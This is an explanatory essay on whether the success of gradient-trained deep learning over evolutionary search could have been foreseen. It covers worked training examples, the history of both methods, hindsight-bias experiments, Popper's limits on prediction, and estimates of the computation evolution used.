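# Could the rise of deep learning over evolutionary search have been foreseen?

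## Gradient training, evolutionary search and what counts as foresight

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produces today's most capable artificial intelligence systems, including the large language models behind chatbots. Nearly all of that training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in small steps, each in the direction that reduces error fastest. Evolutionary search instead varies a population of candidate solutions at random, scores them and builds the next population from the best, roughly as natural selection does with organisms. Both methods have been used for machine learning since the 1950s and 1960s, and serious researchers worked on both for decades. Whether anyone could have foreseen which would win depends partly on how the two methods work and partly on what counts as foresight.

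### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the strengths of the connections, which are called parameters or weights, then adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, Complexity Digest's repost of the announcement of John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton's prize, likens the units to neurons in a brain and the connections to synapses that can grow stronger or weaker. *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, compares the weights to knobs and says a typical system of the time had hundreds of millions of them.

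Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does its task. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, describe the loss as a hilly landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the error, so training a network means searching for low ground.

### One problem, two methods

Take a network with a single unit and two parameters, *w* and *b*. The unit receives a number *x* and outputs *w* times *x*, plus *b*. There are two training examples: for the input 1 the output ought to be 3, and for the input −1 it ought to be −1. Let the loss be the average of the two squared errors. A little algebra turns it into

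loss = (*w* − 2)² + (*b* − 1)²

which is zero at *w* = 2, *b* = 1 and grows with the distance from that point. Start at *w* = 0, *b* = 0. The unit then outputs 0 both times, the errors are 3 and 1, and the loss is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5.

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Here the slopes are 2(*w* − 2) and 2(*b* − 1), which come to −4 and −2 at the starting point. The −4 means that a tiny increase in *w* lowers the loss by about four times as much, so raising *w* from 0 to 0.01 takes the loss from 5 to 4.96. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a step size, which the programmer chooses, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes to 0.4 and *b* to 0.2, and the loss falls to 3.20. The slopes are now −3.2 and −1.6, and a second step brings the loss to 2.05. In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the whole gradient in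 one backward pass, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network.

An evolutionary algorithm does not use the slopes. Suppose it begins with four candidates, A to D, scattered at random around the same starting point. It computes the loss of each and keeps the best two, A and C. Each child then takes its *w* from one survivor and its *b* from either the same survivor or the other, a step called crossover. Mutation adds a small random number to both values.

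| Candidate | Where it comes from | *w* | *b* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random start | 0.3 | −0.2 | 4.33 |
| B | random start | −0.4 | 0.1 | 6.57 |
| C | random start | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.86 |
| D | random start | −0.2 | −0.4 | 6.80 |
| E | *w* from A, *b* from C, mutated | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.40 |
| F | *w* from C, *b* from A, mutated | 0.3 | −0.3 | 4.58 |
| G | both from A, mutated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.25 |
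| H | both from C, mutated | −0.2 | 0.5 | 5.09 |

In one generation, the average loss drops from 5.39 to 4.08 and the lowest loss from 3.86 to 3.25. Child E did well because it combined the better half of each parent, while a mutation made H worse.

One gradient step reached 3.20, and eight scored candidates reached 3.25. The results are close largely because the problem has only two parameters, so a random nudge has a fair chance of pointing roughly the right way. Almost every random nudge to a hundred million parameters would be nearly at right angles to the useful direction. According to the course notes *Random search*, trying random directions scales too badly to be useful for many modern deep-learning applications.

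Evolutionary search still had advantages. *The Basics*, a chapter from a textbook on neuroevolution (the use of evolutionary algorithms to set the parameters or structure of neural networks), points out that the method needs only a way to score candidates. It can therefore work where a gradient is hard to get or does not exist, such as when a robot learns only after a long series of movements whether it succeeded, or when the goal is to improve the layout of the network itself. Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though better solutions exist elsewhere. A population of varied candidates might escape local optima, but the same chapter notes that in practice the survivors of a simple genetic algorithm tend to settle into one as well.

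The border between the methods is also not quite sharp. Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that perturb numerical parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that scored well. In the versions that *The Basics* derives from work of the 1990s and 2000s, the algorithm weights every perturbation by its score, including the bad ones, and averages the results. If we measure each loss against the average of the four and take 0.3 as the typical size of a perturbation, applying this method to A, B, C and D gives estimated slopes of −3.4 and −2.8. The true slopes are −4 and −2. An evolution strategy of this kind is a gradient method that works from a noisy estimate, and it has to run trials to get that estimate.

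### The other contenders and a short chronology

Evolutionary search was one of several rivals to deep learning. The "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. Game-tree search, which examines possible moves and replies many turns ahead, enabled IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kernel methods, best known through the support vector machine, classified a new case by a mathematical measure of its similarity to training cases. An advantage of these methods is that their training problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find.

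The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks* (2024) traces neural networks to the 1940s. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. Ingo Rechenberg and others developed evolution strategies from the 1960s, and John Holland introduced genetic algorithms, the family the worked example belongs to, in the 1970s. Interest in networks had fallen by then, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 the limits of what a single layer can compute. Paul Werbos set out an early form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. Much of the field moved to kernel methods during the 1990s and 2000s. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever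 and Hinton entered a deep network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Running on graphics processors, it nearly halved the error rate. Deep networks succeeded in speech recognition, translation and Go within a few years, and gradient-trained networks have led in most of artificial intelligence since.

### What would count as foresight

Foreseeing the rise of deep learning could mean predicting its direction, its method or its date, and a person might get some of these right and not others. Predicting the direction means expecting somebody to find a way to build capable machines with much less computation than a rerun of evolution would need. Predicting the method means expecting that way to be gradient descent on neural networks, and predicting the date means saying when it would succeed. The method is a good deal harder to predict than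 the direction, because a forecast of direction comes true if any of a dozen efficient methods works, while a forecast of method needs a particular one to work and the others to fall behind.

Dates are even harder to predict. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as an invented dialogue by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the author's stand-in observes that people predicted nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. He argues that the timing of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about algorithms, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge would require. Only the first follows a regular trend, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to make a predicted date unreliable. A well-known forecast from the early 2020s by the researcher Ajeya Cotra fits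 this pattern. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says she was right that larger networks and more computation would keep improving results, but that her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible.

Whether the rise of deep learning could have been foreseen also depends on who was forecasting. Neural-network specialists knew from experience what their systems could nearly do, and they knew of results that few others followed. Most other AI researchers judged by published comparisons and by what respected colleagues worked on. Outside forecasters had neither kind of evidence and relied on general quantities such as the price of computation or the size of the brain. Even the date of success differs between these groups. LeCun and colleagues wrote that mainstream computer vision researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks,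 the type used for images, until the ImageNet contest of 2012. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading, because such networks, running on graphics processors, had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with half the error rate of human beings. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the 2011 win could have been plain to people who entered such contests and still made little impression on everyone else. In that case, a forecast of success made in early 2012 would have taken real foresight from an outsider, while a specialist would have been doing little more than reporting known results.

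Evidence of foresight should include a dated statement made before the outcome was known. Yudkowsky's dialogue doesn't meet this standard, because it opens in 1988 but he admits in the first lines that there is no record of him, then eight years old, having said any of it. The statement should also give reasons that people could have had at the time, since a lucky guess can be worded the same way as an insight. Those reasons must favour the predicted method over its rivals. "Machines will one day learn for themselves" would have come true under evolution, kernel methods or backpropagation, so someone who wrote it in 1985 did not foresee deep learning. "Networks trained by backpropagation will overtake evolved ones as they grow, because a gradient gives a direction for every weight at once" would have counted as foresight, because it gives a reason for backpropagation to outperform evolution.

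The demand about rivals matters most because researchers tend to believe in what they research. If every method has its believers, some group will turn out to have been right whatever happens, so the fact that some people trusted neural networks in 1990 is weak evidence that the outcome was knowable. We have to ask whether they had better grounds than the people who trusted genetic algorithms, and whether the same kind of reasoning had a decent record elsewhere.

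### Hindsight bias

Anyone judging whether the rise of deep learning could have been foreseen already knows that it happened, and that knowledge distorts their judgement. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the classic demonstration in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), using three experiments with students at two Israeli universities.

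In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students also read a sentence stating which ending had occurred, which was false for three groups in four. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory 33.8% on average, and those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkas won gave that ending 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Across all the events, students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The report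 roughly doubled the odds students gave an outcome, with a larger effect on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones.

Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the passage had been, on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among Hebrew-speaking students told of a British victory, 4.11 among those told of a Gurka victory and 4.28 among those told nothing. This may be the more troubling result for the history of AI, because a reader who knows about AlexNet will treat the 1986 backpropagation paper as a signal and the genetic-algorithm papers of the same years as noise before forming any opinion about probabilities.

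The shift in the first experiment could have been reasonable, because an outcome is information. Somebody who learns that the Gurkas won may sensibly conclude that mountain warfare favoured them more than the passage suggested. Fischhoff granted this, and added that nobody can say what the right probability for a unique event would have been. His second experiment avoided the problem by telling eighty students, who read passages with outcomes attached, to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than uninformed students did, which was not statistically distinguishable from the original 10.8. In one clinical case, uninformed students gave an outcome 39.4%, while students who were falsely told it had happened and tried to ignore it gave it 57.3%. Learning from the outcome cannot justify this, because the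 students were asked what they would have thought before they learned it. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Being told an outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points.

People also misremember their own predictions. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked up to six months later what they had predicted, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. So even a researcher's honest recollection, decades later, of having always known that neural networks would work is weak evidence that they did know.

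Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect. The large successful replication is substantial evidence for the bias, though the two failures are a reason not to assume that it affects everybody.

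Hindsight bias also doesn't show that an outcome was unforeseeable. Fischhoff later explained in *Hindsight bias* that he designed his tasks to separate the bias from what people can learn by knowing what happened. His figures also limit how much the bias can explain. Suppose someone now feels 95% sure that gradient descent was bound to win, which is odds of 19 to 1. If hindsight doubled those odds, they would be 9.5 to 1 without it, or still about 90%. The distortion may be much greater for an outcome that people have lived with for a decade than for a paragraph about Nepal, but the experiments don't settle whether it is. They do give a strong reason to prefer what people wrote before 2012 to what anyone finds obvious now.

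### Popper and the limits of prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, against Marxism and other theories that claim to have found its laws. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets out the steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, there can be no theory of history on the model of physics, and the search for one is a mistake. The argument depends on the claim about knowledge, which Popper briefly defended by saying that a person who could say today what science will discover tomorrow would have discovered it already. He admitted that this fell short of a proof. His fuller version, as the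 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises it, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the farming methods of his day and could not allow for those that people had yet to invent.

Popper's argument proves less than its conclusion suggests. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon objects that Popper makes his conclusion true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not yet know, then of course nobody knows it, but that leaves open how much of it there will be and whether people can already foresee some of what lies ahead. Gordon also mentions the milder reply that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century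 predicted television without any idea of how to build a set, but he chooses not to rely on it.

People can foresee the direction of a technology without knowing the method. They could predict television, for example, without knowing how its circuits would work. Similarly, someone in 1960 could have expected a more efficient route to machine intelligence than evolution without knowing what it was. But predicting the method in full would have meant describing backpropagation, and therefore inventing it. Popper's argument applies most strongly to predictions of a method that does not yet exist.

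Backpropagation was in print by 1986, so Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted has much less force from then on. It was still unknown whether backpropagation would keep working in networks thousands of times larger than anyone had trained, and which further tricks it would need. The tricks were future knowledge in Popper's sense. The question of scale was closer to an experiment that nobody could yet afford to run, and people often forecast the results of experiments. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. One prediction of that kind is that if computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, networks trained by gradient descent will beat hand-written rules at recognising objects.

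To put a date on it, a forecaster must also assume that computing will become that cheap by a given year. Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. The falling price of computation is a trend, so a forecaster who extended it to 2010 or 2020 needed some reason to think that chip-makers would keep finding ways to continue it, which depended on knowledge that nobody yet had.

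## The view that evolution would produce capable machines, and what it would cost

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Someone choosing among methods in 1960 or 1990 could point out that evolution had already worked once, which nobody could then say of backpropagation or expert systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way from the 1970s. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible before people managed it, and Moravec argued that intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence.

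Evolutionary search also had practical attractions. It needs only a score for each candidate, so people could use it without a theory of how minds work, and could apply it to computer programs, circuits or robot bodies, where swapping one instruction or wire changes the result abruptly. The work is easy to divide among machines, because a thousand computers can score a thousand candidates at once while exchanging little more than the scores and the survivors.

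Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people often run together. The first treats evolution as a method that will produce intelligence again if genetic algorithms are run on fast enough computers. The second treats it as evidence about difficulty. If a blind process could find intelligence, the problem cannot be terribly hard, and engineers will probably solve it somehow. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolution of human intelligence makes genetic algorithms one way to get there, but not the only way or the easiest. The argument about difficulty therefore supports a forecast of progress toward machine intelligence, but gives no reason to prefer evolution to gradient descent. Only the argument about method does that, and it depends on how much computation the search would need.

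### Turing, Friedberg and the first attempts

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes to the structure corresponded to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement took the place of natural selection.

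Turing hoped to go faster than nature, because "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages". He proposed a form of evolution guided by an experimenter, and expected most of the speed to come from the experimenter's intelligence. An experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could choose a change likely to cure it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

Turing also noticed how little a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments alone. If the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing thought that a machine would need at most about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well in his imitation game, the conversational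 test now named after him. If all of that had to arrive as yes-or-no verdicts, one per second without a break, the teaching would take about 32 years. The score in an evolutionary algorithm similarly carries little information. Turing wanted to add a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

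Richard Friedberg tried something closer to blind mutation in *A Learning Machine* (1958). As a medical student spending the summer of 1957 at IBM, he used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer called Herman, together with a "Teacher" that judged its results and a "Learner" that altered its program. The Learner tried many programs and came to favour, at each position, the instruction most often present in successful trials. Friedberg had high hopes, arguing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, that getting a machine to translate languages, practise a profession or direct an organisation would require either an exact science of those activities or a machine that could manage without precise instructions. His paper reported "limited success", and he told the newspaper that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first person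 to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

Campaigne (1959), in *Some experiments in machine learning*, worked out how long Friedberg's method would take on larger problems. The machine had made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. A task composed of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time, because the chances multiply. If a random program does one task correctly once in 300,000 tries, a program that has to do two such tasks, with no credit for doing only one, will succeed about once in 90 billion.

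Learning the parts of a problem separately avoids this multiplication. In the example above, two jobs learned separately need about 600,000 tries, not 90 billion. In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) found that it helped to split a problem and take the parts in order of difficulty. But somebody has to know where to split the problem, and that requires some of the understanding that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Minsky (1961) concluded more generally in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence* that searching a large space of attempted solutions is usually "an enormously inefficient process".

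Programs are also unusually hard to improve by mutation. Changing one instruction in a working program nearly always breaks it, so a program one step away from success often scores no better than a random one. In a neural network, by contrast, a small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the output. Friedberg's failure was therefore weaker evidence against evolving networks than against evolving code.

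### Fogel, Holland, Koza and de Garis

The engineer Lawrence Fogel chose simpler candidates. With Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, he described in *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966) how to evolve finite-state machines, which move between a few internal states as symbols arrive and emit a symbol at each step. Mutation added or deleted a state, or changed a transition between states. Fogel thought that intelligence depended on predicting one's surroundings, so he selected the machines that best predicted the next symbol in a sequence. They did well on simple patterns. When the sequence marked which whole numbers were prime, the population drifted towards a machine that always answered "not prime", which is correct more often as primes become rarer. Much the same objective, predicting the next piece of a text, later proved extremely productive for training large language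 models, but Fogel's search method could not exploit it.

John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) set out a theory of why genetic algorithms should work. Holland wrote each candidate as a string of digits. Any string contains many shorter patterns, so scoring one string gives a little evidence about all of them. Good patterns spread through the population, and crossover brings together patterns that arose in different parents. In theory, this made genetic algorithms an efficient general-purpose search method, and they did become a common tool for engineering design and scheduling. The theory held up less well in the early 1990s, when Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland built test problems out of the kind of patterns that crossover was meant to combine. A simple program that flipped one digit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, solved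 them about ten times faster than the genetic algorithm.

John Koza returned to evolving programs, but he represented them as branching expressions and let crossover swap whole branches, so that the children were still valid programs. His *Genetic Programming* (1992) aimed at computers that solve problems without anyone telling them how. By 2003 he and his colleagues had listed 36 results that they judged competitive with human work, including circuits that duplicated patented inventions. They also reported that the results had grown more substantial as the computation available to them rose by a factor of about 100,000. A believer in evolution could therefore point to improvement with more computation, as a believer in neural networks later could. But genetic programming succeeded on compact designs with a clear numerical score, such as a circuit's frequency response or the signal from a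 small NASA spacecraft antenna, and it never scaled to ordinary software.

Hugo de Garis made the boldest promise when he set out in the 1990s, at the ATR laboratory in Kyoto, to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Special hardware would evolve small neural-network modules at electronic speed, and people would assemble tens of thousands of them into a brain for a robot kitten. Engineers built the machine, designed for about 75 million neurons, but it never produced a working kitten brain. Starlab, the Brussels company where de Garis had moved the work, went bankrupt in 2001. The project had a technical difficulty as well as a financial one. Evolution could design the inside of a module, but people had to decide what each module was for and how thousands of them should fit together, and nobody knew enough about brains to do that.

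### Clune's case in 2019

By the time Jeff Clune published *AI-GAs* (2019), gradient-trained networks dominated the field, and he didn't propose to replace them. Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, objected to what he called the manual path to AI, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and hope eventually to fit them together. He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would search for the components automatically. These algorithms would learn the network's architecture and learning rule, and generate the tasks and environments in which the networks train.

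Clune offered two main reasons. The first was that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, as when networks replaced the hand-made features of older vision systems. The second was that evolution on Earth is an algorithm that produced general intelligence. He accepted that the approach would need a great deal of computation, and he left open whether the outer search should be evolutionary at all. The inner learners could use gradient descent. The arrangement is similar to nature's, where a slow process shapes the learner and a fast one lets each individual learn. Because Clune's proposal allows gradient descent, it is compatible with everything that deep learning had achieved by 2019, but it gives no support to the older hope that evolution alone would train the networks.

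### The computation in all animal brains

The computation needed to rely on evolution for everything is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed, but writers on this subject often use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either.

The best-known estimate is the "evolution anchor" in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system if human methods were only about as efficient as natural selection. Her answer was the total computation done by all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans, which she estimated by multiplying their combined rate of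 computation by the length of that period.

For the time, she took about 600 million years since the first animals with neurons, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the rate, she needed the number of animals alive at a typical moment and the computation each performs. Tiny worms called nematodes number between 10²⁰ and 10²² today. The laboratory species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra allowed each worm 10⁴ FLOP per second. Taking the middle figure for the population, the sum is

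10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁵ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Large brains hardly affect the result. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms, but humans did not exist for almost all of evolutionary history. Cotra thought the anchor was a poor guide to the compute actually needed and gave it a weight of 10% among her six hypotheses. She gave another 10% to the possibility that the methods of 2020 would need even more.

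Her figure is 10⁴¹, but commentators quote others. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it as 10⁴⁵, which is ten thousand times too high, and Yudkowsky's dialogue dismisses a figure of 10⁴³.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012 but expressed it as a rate. They counted 10¹⁹ insects, generously gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of the neuron's electrical behaviour. More detailed models need up to ten thousand times more than Hodgkin–Huxley, and more abstract ones up to a thousand times less than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at between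 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the totals are between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's 10⁴¹ falls inside that range, but the low end looks like a mistake. In the most abstract model, each neuron takes about 1 FLOP per second to simulate. Multiplying by 10²⁵ neurons and by the billionfold speed-up gives 10³⁴ FLOP per second, not 10³¹, and raises the total to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The corrected figure better fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that another century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap. At the pace they assumed, a century would raise the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the day from 10¹⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP per second, which would just reach the printed low end but fall a thousand times short of the corrected one.

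Both estimates appeared too late to guide the researchers of the 1970s or 1980s, but someone could have made a rough one much earlier. The insect count that Shulman and Bostrom used and the Hodgkin–Huxley model both date from 1952. Anyone who multiplied such numbers together in 1970 would have seen that a straightforward rerun of evolution required an infeasible amount of computation, even if the result was off by a factor of a million.

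### Comparing evolution with trained models

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) times as much. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the world's nematodes perform as much computation as GPT-3's training in a hundredth of a second. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of Cotra's figure, cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is about two seconds of nematode activity and gives a ratio of 5 × 10¹⁵. Assuming a round 10²⁶ FLOP for a model of 2026, training equals ten seconds of nematode activity and the ratio is 10¹⁵. If the true figure for a particular model is ten times higher or lower, the gap is still at least fourteen orders of magnitude.

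These ratios do not measure the efficiency of gradient descent relative to evolution. Measuring that would require giving both methods the same task, starting point and standard of success, and counting their computation in the same way.

Evolution produced human beings and every other animal, while GPT-3 produced text. Their starting points differ even more, because GPT-3, unlike natural selection, could learn from what evolved brains had already produced. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, almost all of which people had written.

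The two figures also differ in what they include. Cotra's total includes all the activity of every worm's nervous system while the worm fed and moved, though little of that activity helped to select better nervous systems. GPT-3's figure covers one training run and leaves out the failed experiments and decades of research that produced its design. A fairer count would lower Cotra's total and raise GPT-3's.

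The two totals also describe different levels of learning. Evolution searched for the design of a learner, while training a network is closer to what one learner does in its lifetime. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of 32. That is 10 times the computation used to train GPT-3, whereas the total for evolution is 10¹⁸ times as much.

Cotra drew a more careful inference from such comparisons. AlphaStar, an AI system that played the video game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to less than one second of evolution. If human methods were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. It was clearly more capable at some tasks, which Cotra took as a reason to think that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be more than enough. This is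 good evidence that researchers can succeed with less computation than evolution used, but it does not show which of their advantages mattered, since AlphaStar had gradients, a purpose-built design and a practice game that took little compute to run.

Even in 2020, with GPT-3 in existence, Cotra, a careful forecaster, thought gradient-based training might need nearly as much computation as rerunning evolution. The median estimates in Cotra's forecast for training a transformative neural network ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the system must act before receiving feedback on whether it succeeded. The top of that range is only a thousand times below the evolution anchor.

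### The cost of a world to evolve in

A programmer repeating evolution would have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only their brains. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of the computation the environment would require. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested two benchmarks, the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, which ran at about 4 × 10¹³. Running either for the whole of evolutionary time would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a negligible amount compared with 10⁴¹.

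That result depends on all the animals sharing one copy of the world. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the environment would take tens of millions of times more computation than the brains. A shared world is more sensible. Suppose it gets as much computation as the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, spread over the Earth's 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Each plot ten metres square then has 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, four times the Minecraft figure, and the total computation only doubles. It is unknown whether a world of that quality would be rich enough for intelligence to evolve.

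The blogger known as meanderingmoose argues in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that counting neurons is the wrong way to estimate evolution's computation. The brain's computations improve the brain during one lifetime, but evolution changes DNA through the survival of whole organisms in their surroundings, so a heart or a digestive system matters as much as a neuron. He therefore wants to simulate molecules. He assumes one operation per atom per second, 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of a million for all other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The post misprints the total as 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct. This is an upper limit on a very literal copy of evolution. It is little help in estimating what an engineer would need, because nothing suggests that selecting for intelligence requires simulating every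 atom in an organism.

Ege Erdil, another forecaster, used physics to estimate a limit on the total. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year from the Sun, enough in theory to erase 10⁴⁷ bits at the temperature of outer space. Erdil then reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because the Earth is warmer than space, a FLOP takes many bit erasures, real systems fall far short of the theoretical limit, and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

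Ahuja and Schmidt revised Erdil's method because real organisms compute far less efficiently than Landauer's limit allows. They converted energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain, or of a whole human body. They still expected an upper bound, since the average joule of sunlight surely supports less computation than a joule used by a brain.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
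|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Simulating all neurons, at several levels of detail | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | All nervous systems, mostly tiny worms | 10⁴¹ |
| meanderingmoose | Every atom in living things and their environment | 10⁶⁰ |
| Erdil | Earth's energy supply, starting from Landauer's limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | Earth's energy supply, at body or brain efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
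| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | The same | 2 × 10³⁷ to 9 × 10³⁷ |

Ahuja and Schmidt's published summary gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as the new upper bound, which is one-fifth of Cotra's number, a trivial change on this scale. The bound is also hard to reproduce from the method they describe. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy supply would yield about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The lower published figures must come from large further reductions in their spreadsheet, or from an error. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting evolution into FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed", and it would be unwise to treat their bound as firmer than the estimate it replaces.

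### What an engineer could save

Someone trying to evolve an intelligent machine would not copy the inefficiencies of natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Intelligence uses energy and slows growth, so selection often worked against it, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. An engineer can run a computer on electricity without having to evolve cell metabolism. Cotra adds that natural populations, whose size depends on the food supply, were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals survived.

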